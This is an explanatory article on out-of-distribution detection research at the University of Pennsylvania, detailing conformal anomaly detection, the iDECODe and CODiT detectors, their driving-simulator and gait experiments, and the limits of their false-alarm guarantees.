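# Out-of-distribution detection for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems at the University of Pennsylvania

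## The problem, the research group and the statistical method they share

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing when a running machine-learning system's input no longer resembles its training data. Since the early 2020s, a group around the computer scientist Insup Lee at the University of Pennsylvania has worked on this problem for cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment such as a car, a robot or a medical device.

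An automatic braking system in a driving simulator shows why out-of-distribution detection matters. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes a car whose neural network estimates the distance to whatever is ahead from each camera image. A second program uses that estimate to set the braking force. During training the obstacle was always another car, and the system stops in time behind one. When the obstacle is a bicycle, the network misjudges the distance and the car hits it. The camera and brakes work, and the network computes exactly the function it learned, but it learned that function only from examples with a car ahead.

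The distance estimator is a learning-enabled component, meaning that its behaviour is learned from data rather than programmed. The picture of the bicycle is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) define such inputs as ones that come from a different probability distribution than the training data, though they acknowledge that machine learning has no settled definition of the term. Experimenters have no explicit description of the training distribution, only the images and the process that produced them, so they decide what counts as OOD when they design their experiments. In the braking simulator, rain above level 20 on a scale of 100 counts as OOD, as does any obstacle other than a car.

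Testing before release does not remove the problem, because the test images usually come from the same conditions as the training images. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built the braking system and measured an average error of 0.56 metres on test images. In one simulated drive with heavier rain, the error rose to almost 11 metres and the car hit the one in front, even though the rain was only a visual effect and did not make the road more slippery. Designers also cannot rely on low confidence as a warning, because neural networks often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022, *iDECODe*).

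A separate monitor can therefore check the inputs and raise an alarm so that a human driver or another controller can take over. But Lin and Lee (2025) note in *Monitor and Recover* that needless alarms from medical monitors have made hospital staff less attentive and endangered patients, and that a machine which declines to decide is no help when no human is there to step in. So a usable monitor needs some control over how often it raises false alarms.

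### The people and the money

Lee directs the PRECISE Center (Penn Research in Embedded Computing and Integrated Systems Engineering), which opened in September 2008. Lee writes in *Welcome to PRECISE!* that its purpose is to bring electrical engineers and computer scientists together to study how machines interact with the physical world. By its fifteenth anniversary, the center had received over $60 million in grants from industry, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the US Departments of Defense, Transportation and Energy, according to Penn Engineering's *The PRECISE Center Turns 15* (2023). Its earlier work includes F1TENTH, a platform for racing small autonomous cars, and Verisig, a tool for verifying the safety of neural network controllers.

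The ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy) is younger and broader than PRECISE. By its own account, it began in the summer of 2022 under the computer scientist Rajeev Alur. *About ASSET* describes its role as starting collaborations among existing Penn groups, in fields from programming languages to robotics, and connecting them with the medical school. PRECISE is not a branch of ASSET; Penn Engineering's *Centers + Institutes* page lists the two separately.

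The research line belongs to PRECISE, and ASSET later became a channel of support for part of it. The papers' acknowledgements fit this history. The iDECODe paper, published before ASSET existed, acknowledges support from the Army, the NSF, and the Air Force Research Laboratory together with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For the 2025 safety monitor, Lee's student Vivian Lin and colleagues thank the Army, the Air Force, DARPA and the NSF, as well as the AI arm of Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a gift to ASSET. The ASSET Center reports that AWS gave $840,000 in one year to support 12 doctoral students, including Lin, who was developing a predictive safety monitor for autonomous vehicles. The PRECISE Center nonetheless titled its announcement of the monitor's award nomination *PRECISE Paper Nominated for Best Paper Award at ICCPS 2025* (2025).

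The group's main outside partner is SRI, a research institute in Menlo Park, California. SRI researchers Susmit Jha and Anirban Roy co-authored several of the group's papers, including iDECODe and the 2025 safety monitor paper. Ramneet Kaur, first author of iDECODe, finished a Penn doctorate on screening OOD inputs in December 2023 and joined SRI the next month, according to Kaur's website. At Penn, Oleg Sokolsky is another regular co-author, and the statistician Edgar Dobriban worked on iDECODe.

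### Conformal anomaly detection

The group's detectors measure strangeness in different ways, but the 2022 and 2024 systems both use inductive conformal anomaly detection to turn that measurement into an alarm. Laxhammar and Falkman introduced this procedure in 2015, building on older work by Vovk and others.

1. Split the in-distribution data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model on the proper training set only, and use it to define a non-conformity score: a number that says how unlike the training data an input is. Higher means stranger.
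3. Score every calibration input and store the results.
4. When a new input arrives, score it in the same way.
5. Compute the conformal p-value:

   p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score + 1) / (number of calibration inputs + 1)

6. Raise an alarm if p is below a threshold fixed in advance.

Suppose the calibration set holds 99 images and two of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03, which is below a threshold of 0.05, so the monitor raises an alarm. If seven calibration images had scored at least as high, p would have been 0.08 and the new image would have passed.

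The split in step 1 saves computation and keeps the comparison fair. An earlier form of the method had no separate calibration set and recomputed every training score whenever a new input arrived, which can be too slow for a moving car. A model has also usually fitted its training data closely, so those inputs would get unnaturally low scores and any new input would look unusual by comparison.

The method guarantees that the false alarm rate cannot exceed the chosen threshold. Suppose a new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, and no two of the 100 scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank, and the ranks from highest to lowest correspond to p = 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1. Only the top four ranks give a p below 0.05, so the chance of a false alarm at that threshold is 4%. The same reasoning works for any calibration set and any threshold.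 Ties only raise p and make alarms rarer. The "+ 1" in the formula counts the new input itself, so with 99 calibration images p can never fall below 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 or less therefore requires more calibration data.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, though exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence with a common distribution. It can fail even when nothing unsafe is happening, for example because consecutive video frames resemble each other. The group addressed this problem in its later work on sequences.

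Even where the condition holds, the bound limits only the average false alarm rate over possible calibration sets and new inputs. For one particular set of 99 images and a threshold of 0.05, the true false alarm rate is 4%, give or take about two percentage points, so an unlucky set can leave a system permanently above 5%. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation, and the experiments in this line of work typically use a thousand inputs or more. A p-value of 0.03 also does not mean that the input has a 97% chance of being OOD. As Cai and Koutsoukos observe, it may be a rare example from the training distribution.

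Most seriously, the guarantee does not limit missed detections, because the counting argument does not involve OOD inputs. A detector that ignored the camera and flagged 5% of images at random would satisfy a 5% bound on false alarms but miss 95% of the bicycles. The guarantee holds for any score, however poor, and the detector's ability to catch OOD inputs depends entirely on the score. This is why most of the group's inventive work has gone into step 2, and why only experiments can measure how many OOD inputs a detector catches.

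A 5% false alarm rate on single images is high for a car. The braking system receives 20 images a second, so that rate could mean one false alarm per second on average. A detector therefore almost has to combine evidence from multiple images.

### The Vanderbilt detector

Cai and Koutsoukos, at Vanderbilt University, applied conformal anomaly detection to simulated driving in 2020. They provided a score for camera images and a way of combining the evidence. Yang and colleagues later used the Vanderbilt braking simulator and compared against the Vanderbilt detector as a baseline.

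The score comes from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. The network learns to do this on ordinary driving scenes, so it should rebuild ordinary scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. The squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image is the non-conformity score. The rebuilding has a random element, and the detector exploits it by rebuilding each camera image several times, say ten, which yields ten scores and ten p-values. (Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the "+ 1" terms in the p-value. With their 2,040 calibration images the difference is negligible.)

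A martingale test then combines the ten p-values into one number. It works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value p multiplies the gambler's money by b × p^(b−1), where b is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the bet favors small p-values. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar inputs, the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. With b = 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the money by about 0.7, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Ten p-values of 0.01 turn one dollar into almost ten million. The detector averages over all values of b, so its designer doesn't have to choose one.

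The last stage accumulates evidence across camera images. For each new image, the monitor adds the logarithm of the gambler's winnings to a running total and subtracts a fixed amount, never letting the total go below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, and one odd image is not enough to trigger it. In one normal drive, the p-values dropped when the autoencoder rebuilt a speed limit sign poorly, but they recovered once the car had passed the sign.

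Cai and Koutsoukos tested this on 200 simulated drives, 92 of which had heavier rain than any in the training data. The detector caught all 92 and, depending on the settings, raised false alarms in none or two of the other 108. The average delay was 17 to 20 frames, or just under a second, during which a car at 95 km/h travels about 25 metres. Computing time was tighter than the paper's summary suggests. Frames were 50 milliseconds apart, and the detector took about 37 milliseconds with ten rebuilt images but 75 with twenty, which was too slow.

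A second version of the detector takes only about 2 milliseconds. It replaces the autoencoder with a network trained to map familiar images close to a fixed central point, and scores each image by its distance from that point. This gives one p-value per frame, so the martingale test runs over a sliding window of the last 5 to 20 frames.

In both versions, the conformal bound covers the comparison of a single p-value with a single threshold, but not the final alarm. That alarm also depends on the limit and, in the first version, the allowance. Cai and Koutsoukos chose these values by a search that kept the average delay under 25 frames. Their simulations produced few false alarms, but this is good evidence only for the conditions they simulated, and the alarm has no guaranteed false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues also criticize such detectors because users have to tune them on validation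 data to keep false alarms down.

### Measuring catches and false alarms

Because the guarantee doesn't cover misses, researchers compare detectors on test data with known answers. The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing scores, but it is a little remote from practice because it includes thresholds that produce far more false alarms than any driver would tolerate.

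A more concrete measure is the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. The experimenter sets the threshold so that, say, 10% of in-distribution inputs trigger an alarm, then measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, which would be 10% if it flagged inputs at random.

The papers use confusing names for these quantities. Kaur and colleagues call in-distribution inputs "positive", so their "true negative rate at 90% true positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs caught at a 10% false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, so a "false positive" is a false alarm in their work but a missed OOD input in Kaur and colleagues' work. Both groups also use FDR for "false detection rate", meaning the false alarm rate, whereas a statistician would read it as "false discovery rate", the share of alarms that are false.

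The false alarm rate also depends on what is counted. In the driving experiments, the unit is often a whole drive, and a normal drive counts as a false alarm if the detector raises even one alarm during it. This is a much stricter test than counting images. If a detector had a 5% false alarm rate on each image and the images were independent, it would raise at least one alarm in nearly every normal drive of 120 frames. The training drives that Yang and colleagues used averaged about that length.

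## iDECODe: unfamiliar single images and sounds

The conformal procedure accepts any non-conformity score, so the designer has to choose one that is high for unfamiliar inputs. Kaur and colleagues based iDECODe's score on the fact that a neural network learns to cope with rotated, stretched or masked inputs mainly for the kind of data it was trained on. For example, a network trained to tell how a photograph was rotated is usually more accurate on familiar photographs than on others. The size of its error can therefore serve as the score, and the network can be trained without OOD examples.

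### Equivariance as a measure of familiarity

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a known way. In symbols, for every input x and every transformation g in some set,

f(g(x)) = g'(f(x)),

where g' is the matching change to the output. Suppose f gives the position of a car in an image. Shifting the image ten pixels to the right (g) should add ten pixels to that position (g'). For a classifier, g' usually does nothing, because a cat turned on its side is still a cat. This special case is called invariance.

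Some networks are equivariant by design, so the property holds for every input. A network can also learn equivariance from transformed copies of its training data, but it is then not guaranteed to hold for other data. Only learned equivariance can help distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, because built-in equivariance holds for both.

For a network M, the score is L[M(g(x)), g'M(x)]. The loss function L measures the difference between the network's output for the transformed input and the output it should have given. The score has two forms.

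The first form compares a classifier's predictions before and after the transformation. L is the squared difference between the two lists of class probabilities, ‖M(g(x)) − M(x)‖². Kaur and colleagues also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but it did relatively poorly. They point out that this divergence can be small for a familiar input, because the network has learned the invariance, but also for an unfamiliar one, because the network spreads its probabilities almost evenly both times.

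The second form uses a network trained to identify the transformation g, and the score is the network's error, L[M(g(x)), g]. This fits the general definition if the correct output is g whatever the image shows. L can be the squared error if numbers describe the transformation, or the cross-entropy if the network chooses among a few categories of rotation. Cross-entropy is large when the network gives the right category a low probability.

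### Why iDECODe uses several random transformations

To score an input, iDECODe draws n transformations at random from a fixed distribution, computes the error for each, and adds the errors. It scores each calibration input the same way, with fresh draws. It then compares the new input's sum with the calibration sums to compute a conformal p-value.

The guarantee holds even though the new input and the calibration inputs undergo different random transformations. The proof treats each input and its n draws as one package. If the new input comes from the training distribution, its package has the same distribution as the calibration packages and is independent of them. The same function scores each package, so the sums are exchangeable, which gives the usual bound on false alarms. The argument would fail if the monitor used five transformations for calibration and twenty for new inputs, or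 if it drew again whenever an image looked suspicious.

Summing the errors from several transformations works better than using one because a single error is noisy. An unfamiliar image may happen to get one easy rotation, but it is less likely to get five. The gains shrink as the number of transformations, n, grows, because summing cannot correct for familiar images that are hard under almost any transformation or unfamiliar ones that are easy. Each extra transformation also means running the network on another image.

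### The 2022 experiments

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. It is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Kaur and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 of them and held out 5,000 for calibration. Each transformation rescaled the image slightly, rotated it by a multiple of 90 degrees and moved its corners by up to an eighth of its height and width. The network received the original and the transformed image and was trained to predict the 3 × 3 matrix that describes the combined transformation.

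The table gives the percentage of OOD images caught at a 10% false alarm rate, followed by AUROC. The softmax baseline is an older detector that flags an image when a classifier's highest class probability is low.

| OOD images | Caught, n = 1 | Caught, n = 5 | Caught, softmax | AUROC, n = 5 | AUROC, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.1 | 93.8 | 55.7 | 95.7 | 87.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 88.6 | 99.97 | 52.8 | 99.98 | 83.5 |
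| ImageNet (objects) | 60.7 | 70.3 | 59.1 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 55.7 | 64.2 | 66.1 | 86.0 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 43.8 | 48.7 | 50.5 | 78.0 | 83.1 |

The detector performed better with five transformations than with one on every dataset. However, it missed about half the images from CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of tiny photographs as CIFAR-10 but in different classes, while wrongly flagging 10% of familiar images. Increasing the number of transformations, n, to 20 raised the detection rate to only 51%. The softmax baseline still had a higher AUROC on both CIFAR-100 and LSUN.

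The baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Its classifier reused the frozen first part of the transformation network and was 91.5% accurate on CIFAR-10. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used test suite for OOD detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier in the ordinary way to 95.1% accuracy, and the softmax baseline using it reached an average AUROC of 88.0 on CIFAR-100 and a second collection of similar images.

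iDECODe's results also depend heavily on the transformations. When Kaur and colleagues used only rotations, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 78.0 to 83.1, but on Places365 it fell from almost 100 to 88.2. A designer who does not know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive cannot tell which set of transformations to choose. iDECODe can also miss inputs that look obviously different from the familiar data. With house numbers as the familiar data, it detected only 41% of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles at a 10% false alarm rate.

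Kaur and colleagues tested the false alarm bound by repeatedly drawing calibration sets of 1,000 images and trying thresholds from 5% to 50%. The average false alarm rate stayed below the threshold each time.

In a second kind of test, the network trains on a single class and must flag all the others. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, iDECODe reached an AUROC of 91.2, against 90.1 for the best competing method, which also predicts rotations and shifts but has no conformal guarantee. iDECODe scored 90.8 with only one transformation, so summing over several accounted for less than half of the lead. On the twenty broad classes of CIFAR-100, iDECODe averaged 80.7, well below the 89.6 of a method called CSI. During training, CSI treats heavily altered copies of the familiar images as unfamiliar ones.

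Detection was much harder for sounds than for images. Kaur and colleagues sorted twenty kinds of recording, from acoustic guitar to fireworks, into four sets of five, and treated each set in turn as familiar. The transformations blanked out stretches of time or bands of frequency, and the score was the change in a classifier's predictions. With twenty transformations, iDECODe's mean AUROC was 60.1, against 55.3 for the softmax baseline. Guessing gives 50, so neither would be much use as an alarm. Calibration data were also scarce. Each set had only 75 calibration recordings, 15 per class, so no p-value could fall below 1/76, or about 1.3%.

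The last test used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a classifier err. iDECODe separated them from ordinary images with an AUROC between 95.0 and 96.6 across four attack methods and two classifiers. The attacks targeted only the classifiers, so the result applies to an attacker who does not know about iDECODe or ignores it. An attacker who tries to fool both is harder to detect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can easily defeat existing OOD detectors.

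### Where image benchmarks stand now

These results were competitive in 2022, but the field has since moved to larger images and much larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that no single method was best. One of these, RotPred, is closely related to iDECODe and combines rotation prediction with an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, it scored 92.7 against similar-looking OOD images, the best result among methods that train without outlier examples. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it scored 76.5, barely above the softmax baseline's 76.0, and took far longer to run than the simplest detectors.

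Recent detectors do better on the old benchmarks. In *Catalyst* (2026), several methods exceed an average AUROC of 97 on CIFAR-10 across six OOD collections, though telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 is still considered challenging. The larger change is the use of general-purpose vision networks pretrained on enormous unlabeled image collections. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that one such network, DINOv2, surpassed earlier detectors on an ImageNet benchmark with no further training. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used its successor, DINOv3, and reached an AUROC of 94.3 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as OOD. They also found that the choice of detector matters less as the underlying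 network improves.

The comparison with iDECODe is not quite fair, because its network was trained on only 45,000 images, while the DINO networks may have been trained on many pictures of the supposedly unfamiliar objects. That broader training is an advantage for a designer who only wants a good monitor, but the comparison gives little evidence of how well the DINO networks would work with specialized equipment whose images are rare on the internet. Medical imaging now has its own set of benchmarks, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025).

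iDECODe's score is thus dated, but its conformal step is not. A designer could replace the equivariance error with a DINOv3 score, calibrate it on held-out data and keep the same bound on false alarms. Kaur has since taken the conformal approach to language models at SRI: Kaur, Samplawski and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI*, group a model's answers by meaning and return a set designed to contain a correct answer with a chosen probability.

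### When the background triggers the alarm

A detector can keep its false alarm rate low on data like its calibration set and still flag harmless inputs or miss problematic ones. Suppose a classifier learned to tell sitting birds from flying ones, and every sitting bird in its training data was on a tree. A bird on snow is then statistically unfamiliar, but the classifier may still label it correctly, in which case an alarm would only make the classifier less useful. The detector may also miss a picture of an empty tree because the background is familiar.

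*Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for a different definition of OOD. It replaces the training distribution with an "intended distribution", which covers everything the classifier should handle. An input is OOD if the part of it that matters for the classes is improbable under the intended distribution. The bird on snow is in-distribution under this definition, while the empty tree and any picture too blurred for anyone to label are OOD.

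The main algorithm uses a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of the known classes or to the background. The algorithm discards the background pixels, averages the network's confidence over the rest, and classifies the image as OOD if the average is low. A second algorithm, for handwritten digits, reduces an image to a black-and-white shape and compares that shape with one stored example of each digit.

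The segmentation method made large gains on images with misleading backgrounds. It detected 99% of pictures of land or water with no bird in them at a 5% false alarm rate, while the best of five earlier detectors caught 42%. With a classifier meant to distinguish grey hair from other hair, it detected 74% of portraits of bald men, compared with 29% for the best earlier detector.

Kaur and colleagues also trained on pictures of nine everyday objects, such as cups and umbrellas, and tested on photographs taken by visually impaired people. The method did not treat clear photographs of the same objects as stranger than the original test images, whereas the older detectors did. It detected the blurred, dark or obstructed photographs with an AUROC of up to 98.5. It did worse than an older method when digits were the familiar data and pictures of clothing were OOD, catching 45% of the clothing pictures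 at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with the older method's 57%.

One author, Elena Bernardis, works in Penn's dermatology department, but the experiments include no medical images. They also don't include iDECODe, and the closest comparison is with the rotation-and-shift predictor that iDECODe had narrowly beaten on single classes.

Under the new definition, the main algorithm needs a segmentation network for the classes in question, and therefore training images with labels for every pixel. Both algorithms compare the score with a plain threshold instead of computing a conformal p-value, so they have no bound on false alarms. Adding a bound would require calibration images from the intended distribution, including birds on snow, and the lack of such images caused the original problem.

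Ignoring the background is safe only if the monitored network can ignore it too. Under the semantic definition, a picture of a car in heavy rain would normally count as familiar because it still shows a car, but simulated rain threw off the distance estimator in the Vanderbilt braking system and caused a crash. The doctoral thesis that followed, *Screening Out-of-Distribution Inputs for Reliable AI Predictions* (Kaur, 2023), accounts for this by proposing to screen for unknown classes in a way that depends on how robust the classifier is to irrelevant features. It treats changes in conditions as a separate problem, with its own method for predicting whether a classifier will still work. The thesis's medical application is the analysis of human gait.

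Independent evidence suggests the problem is widespread. Most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC when Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted, restyled or newly collected images of known ImageNet classes as familiar.

### Whether the score answers the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that detectors built on supervised classifiers have a flaw that no adjustment will fix. A classifier learns only what separates its own classes. Its features show whether an input is unusual in the ways that separate those classes, and its confidence shows whether it can choose clearly between labels, but neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution.

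In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped almost completely in its internal representation, and a standard distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 53.7. To see how well any such detector could perform, they also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real monitor could not do. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, the classifier's error stayed above 5% on a difficult ImageNet test.

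This criticism applies directly to the audio version of iDECODe, because its score comes from a classifier trained on sound labels. It largely does not apply to the image version, whose network is trained without class labels. That training does not push the network to discard features that fail to separate the classes, and confusion between two labels cannot raise the score.

A network's ability to tell how a picture was transformed also doesn't establish whether the picture came from the training distribution. Dogs, like cats, have their legs at the bottom, so a network that can recognize when a cat is upright can probably do the same for a dog. A familiar object that looks much the same from every side may produce a large error. The low detection rate on CIFAR-100 fits this explanation, though Kaur and colleagues did not test it directly. Still, RotPred's strong results on CIFAR-10 show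 that error in predicting the transformation can be a useful proxy for whether a picture is out of distribution.

No choice of transformations can remove this limit entirely. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that if a new deterministic score does not preserve the order of even one pair of inputs that the old score ranked, the new score does worse on some combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. The proof makes one of the two inputs the familiar data and the other the unfamiliar data. A designer therefore needs some idea of which unfamiliar inputs to expect, and the conformal guarantee cannot provide it.

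## CODiT: unfamiliar sequences in driving video and human gait

iDECODe judges one input at a time, but some failures only become visible over time. When a car skids, each camera frame can look like ordinary driving, and only the movement from frame to frame is wrong. When a camera freezes and sends the same picture over and over, every frame is a normal view of the road. A detector that scores frames one by one has nothing unusual to find in either case, however cleverly it combines the scores.

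Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *CODiT*, call such inputs temporal OOD. A window of consecutive frames is temporal OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training windows but looks familiar when you ignore how its frames follow one another. Fog and snow are non-temporal OOD because they are visible in a single frame. In 2021, Yeli Feng, Daniel Ng and Arvind Easwaran published a detector that uses optical flow, the apparent movement of the image between frames, but it works only on video and has no bound on false alarms. Kaur and colleagues designed CODiT to detect both kinds of OOD input, work with other sensors too, and keep the conformal bound.

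### A score based on the order of frames

CODiT applies iDECODe's idea to time instead of space. It takes a window of 16 frames and treats it in one of five ways:

- playing it at double speed, by skipping every second frame
- shuffling the frames
- reversing their order
- reversing only the second half
- leaving the window alone

A neural network then predicts which of the five treatments the window received, giving each a probability. The score is the cross-entropy, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct treatment. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 0.1, and 0.05 gives about 3. The network trains only on normal windows, so it learns what normal motion looks like forwards, backwards and scrambled. For all five treatments, its error was much higher on videos of real skids than on new videos of normal driving.

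Sixteen identical frames from a frozen camera look the same after every treatment, so the network must output the same five probabilities each time and cannot identify all five treatments correctly. If it assigns a high probability to "left alone", it will score well when the frames were left alone and badly otherwise. Testing a single random treatment might therefore miss the frozen camera, but testing several is unlikely to. A car waiting at a red light also produces nearly identical frames, so the normal recordings need to include such stops to keep the monitor from flagging them.

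### Combining the p-values with Fisher's method

Where iDECODe sums its errors into one p-value, CODiT computes a separate p-value for each transformation and then combines the p-values.

1. Draw one of the five treatments at random, apply it to the new window and measure the network's error.
2. Rank that error among the errors on the calibration windows to get a conformal p-value.
3. Repeat these steps n times, which gives p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
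4. Multiply the p-values: t = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.
5. Compute the Fisher value:

   F = t × [1 + (−ln t) + (−ln t)²/2! + … + (−ln t)ⁿ⁻¹/(n−1)!]

6. Raise an alarm if F is below the threshold.

The formula in step 5 uses a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1925. F is the chance that the product of n independent random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, is t or less. The bracket is needed because the product of several p-values can be small even when none of them is unusual. Two p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.25, but their Fisher value is about 0.6.

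Windows from the same recording resemble each other, so they are not independent calibration data. CODiT therefore picks one window at random from each calibration recording in each of the n rounds. This leaves very few windows to rank against. In the driving experiments, Kaur and colleagues had 13 calibration recordings, so no single p-value could fall below 1/14, or 0.071. At a threshold of 0.05, a detector using one p-value would never raise an alarm. Two p-values of 1/14 give a Fisher value of about 0.032, which is low enough for an alarm.

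### Weather, frozen cameras and skids

Kaur and colleagues recorded normal drives in clear daytime weather in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They used 20 recordings for training, 13 for calibration and 27 for testing. They created OOD drives by adding gradually increasing rain, fog, snow or darkness to the 27 test drives with image-editing software. CODiT used 20 transformations per window.

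The table shows AUROC for individual windows. The β-VAE detector, by Shreyas Ramakrishna and colleagues, also uses an autoencoder but scores the image's compressed representation instead of the rebuilt image.

| Condition | Vanderbilt autoencoder | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 99.7 |
| Night | 50.9 | 95.6 | 75.1 | 98.9 |
| Snow | 53.2 | 97.5 | 95.9 | 96.7 |

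CODiT had the best AUROC in fog and at night, and the second best in snow. The gap in snow was wider at a fixed false alarm rate, where CODiT caught 86% of the snowy windows and the β-VAE detector caught almost all of them. The paper gives this rate as 10% in one place and 5% in another. On average, CODiT flagged the first window in fog and snow, and needed between one and two more windows at night.

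The Vanderbilt detector's near-chance results are surprising, since it caught all 92 rainy drives in Cai and Koutsoukos's own test. Differences in data or tuning may explain the discrepancy, and they make the size of CODiT's lead hard to interpret. The CODiT test also shows little about real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones and changes how people drive.

To simulate the frozen camera, Kaur and colleagues picked a random moment in each of the 27 clear drives and replaced every later frame with the one from that moment. The Vanderbilt and β-VAE detectors did poorly, as one would expect, since they score frames separately. CODiT beat the optical-flow detector, which does take motion into account.

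The skid test used 72 videos of real cars driving normally, divided among training, calibration and testing, and 100 of real cars skidding. CODiT again beat the optical-flow detector. With five transformations per window, widening CODiT's choice from three treatments to all five raised AUROC from between 84.8 and 87.7 to 90.8. The normal videos showed only cars driving straight, so the experiment does not show whether CODiT recognizes skidding in particular or would also flag a car taking an ordinary bend.

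Using more transformations also improves detection, but each takes about 3 milliseconds. Running twenty one after another takes about 60 milliseconds, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames in the Vanderbilt braking system.

### Walking patterns of healthy people and patients

The gait experiment tests CODiT on non-image data. According to the conference version of the paper, *CODiT* (2023), the measurements were collected with force-sensitive resistors attached to the body. The data are sequences of quantities such as stride time, the duration of each stride. A single stride time is a poor indicator of a person's health, but the variation over many strides can differ between healthy people and patients.

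The normal data came from 16 healthy people: six for training, five for calibration and five for testing. The OOD data came from 27 patients, nine each with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease. CODiT applied filters that keep either the fast or the slow variations in the measurements, instead of speeding up or reversing the sequence. The network then predicted which filters had been applied. CODiT used 100 transformations per window. The baseline applied a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the normal data, to measures of how each sequence correlates with itself over time.

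| OOD group | Baseline, 16 steps | CODiT, 16 steps | Baseline, 20 steps | CODiT, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 78.3 | 68.6 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Parkinson's | 74.1 | 85.4 | 74.5 | 84.4 |
| Huntington's | 77.0 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 93.7 |
| All patients | 76.2 | 83.9 | 76.2 | 86.7 |

CODiT separated Huntington's patients from healthy people well. For ALS patients, it did worse than the baseline with 16-step windows and only slightly better with 20-step windows. All these figures depend on the same five healthy test subjects. Each subject contributes many windows, but those windows all reflect one person's gait, so a single unusual walker could noticeably change the results.

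The gait experiment used existing recordings and treated disease as the OOD class. Kaur's thesis describes the detector as a screen for inputs to a medical classifier, but the experiment included no such classifier, so it cannot show whether CODiT's alarms would coincide with a classifier's mistakes. No one ran CODiT in a working medical device. It would also make a doubtful diagnostic test, because a healthy person with a sprained ankle may walk just as differently from the training group as someone with a disease does.

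### Does the false alarm bound hold?

Kaur and colleagues state a theorem that the chance of a false alarm on a window cannot exceed the threshold. In their proof, each calibration set contains one window per recording, so its windows and a new familiar window are independent draws from the same distribution. This makes each p-value valid on its own. They argue that the n p-values are also independent, because CODiT draws the n transformations and the n calibration sets independently. Fisher's method combines independent p-values into a single valid one.

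Independent random draws do not guarantee independent p-values, because all the draws act on the same new window and the same few calibration recordings. For example, a familiar window may be hard to interpret because the car is crawling and little moves between frames. The network will then probably make large errors in every round, and all the p-values will be low.

Fisher's method would treat that agreement as strong evidence. It combines 20 p-values of 0.2 into a single value under 0.01. This is right if the p-values are independent, since so many low values would rarely occur together. But if the 20 rounds repeat one comparison, the evidence is no stronger than a single p-value of 0.2, and one familiar window in five would produce a p-value that low.

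In this extreme case, with 13 calibration recordings and a 5% threshold, CODiT would raise an alarm whenever the new window ranked among the three strangest of the 14, which would happen for 21% of familiar windows. The actual rate should be lower, because different transformations partly test different things. The AUROC figures are unaffected, since they depend only on how the Fisher values rank the windows.

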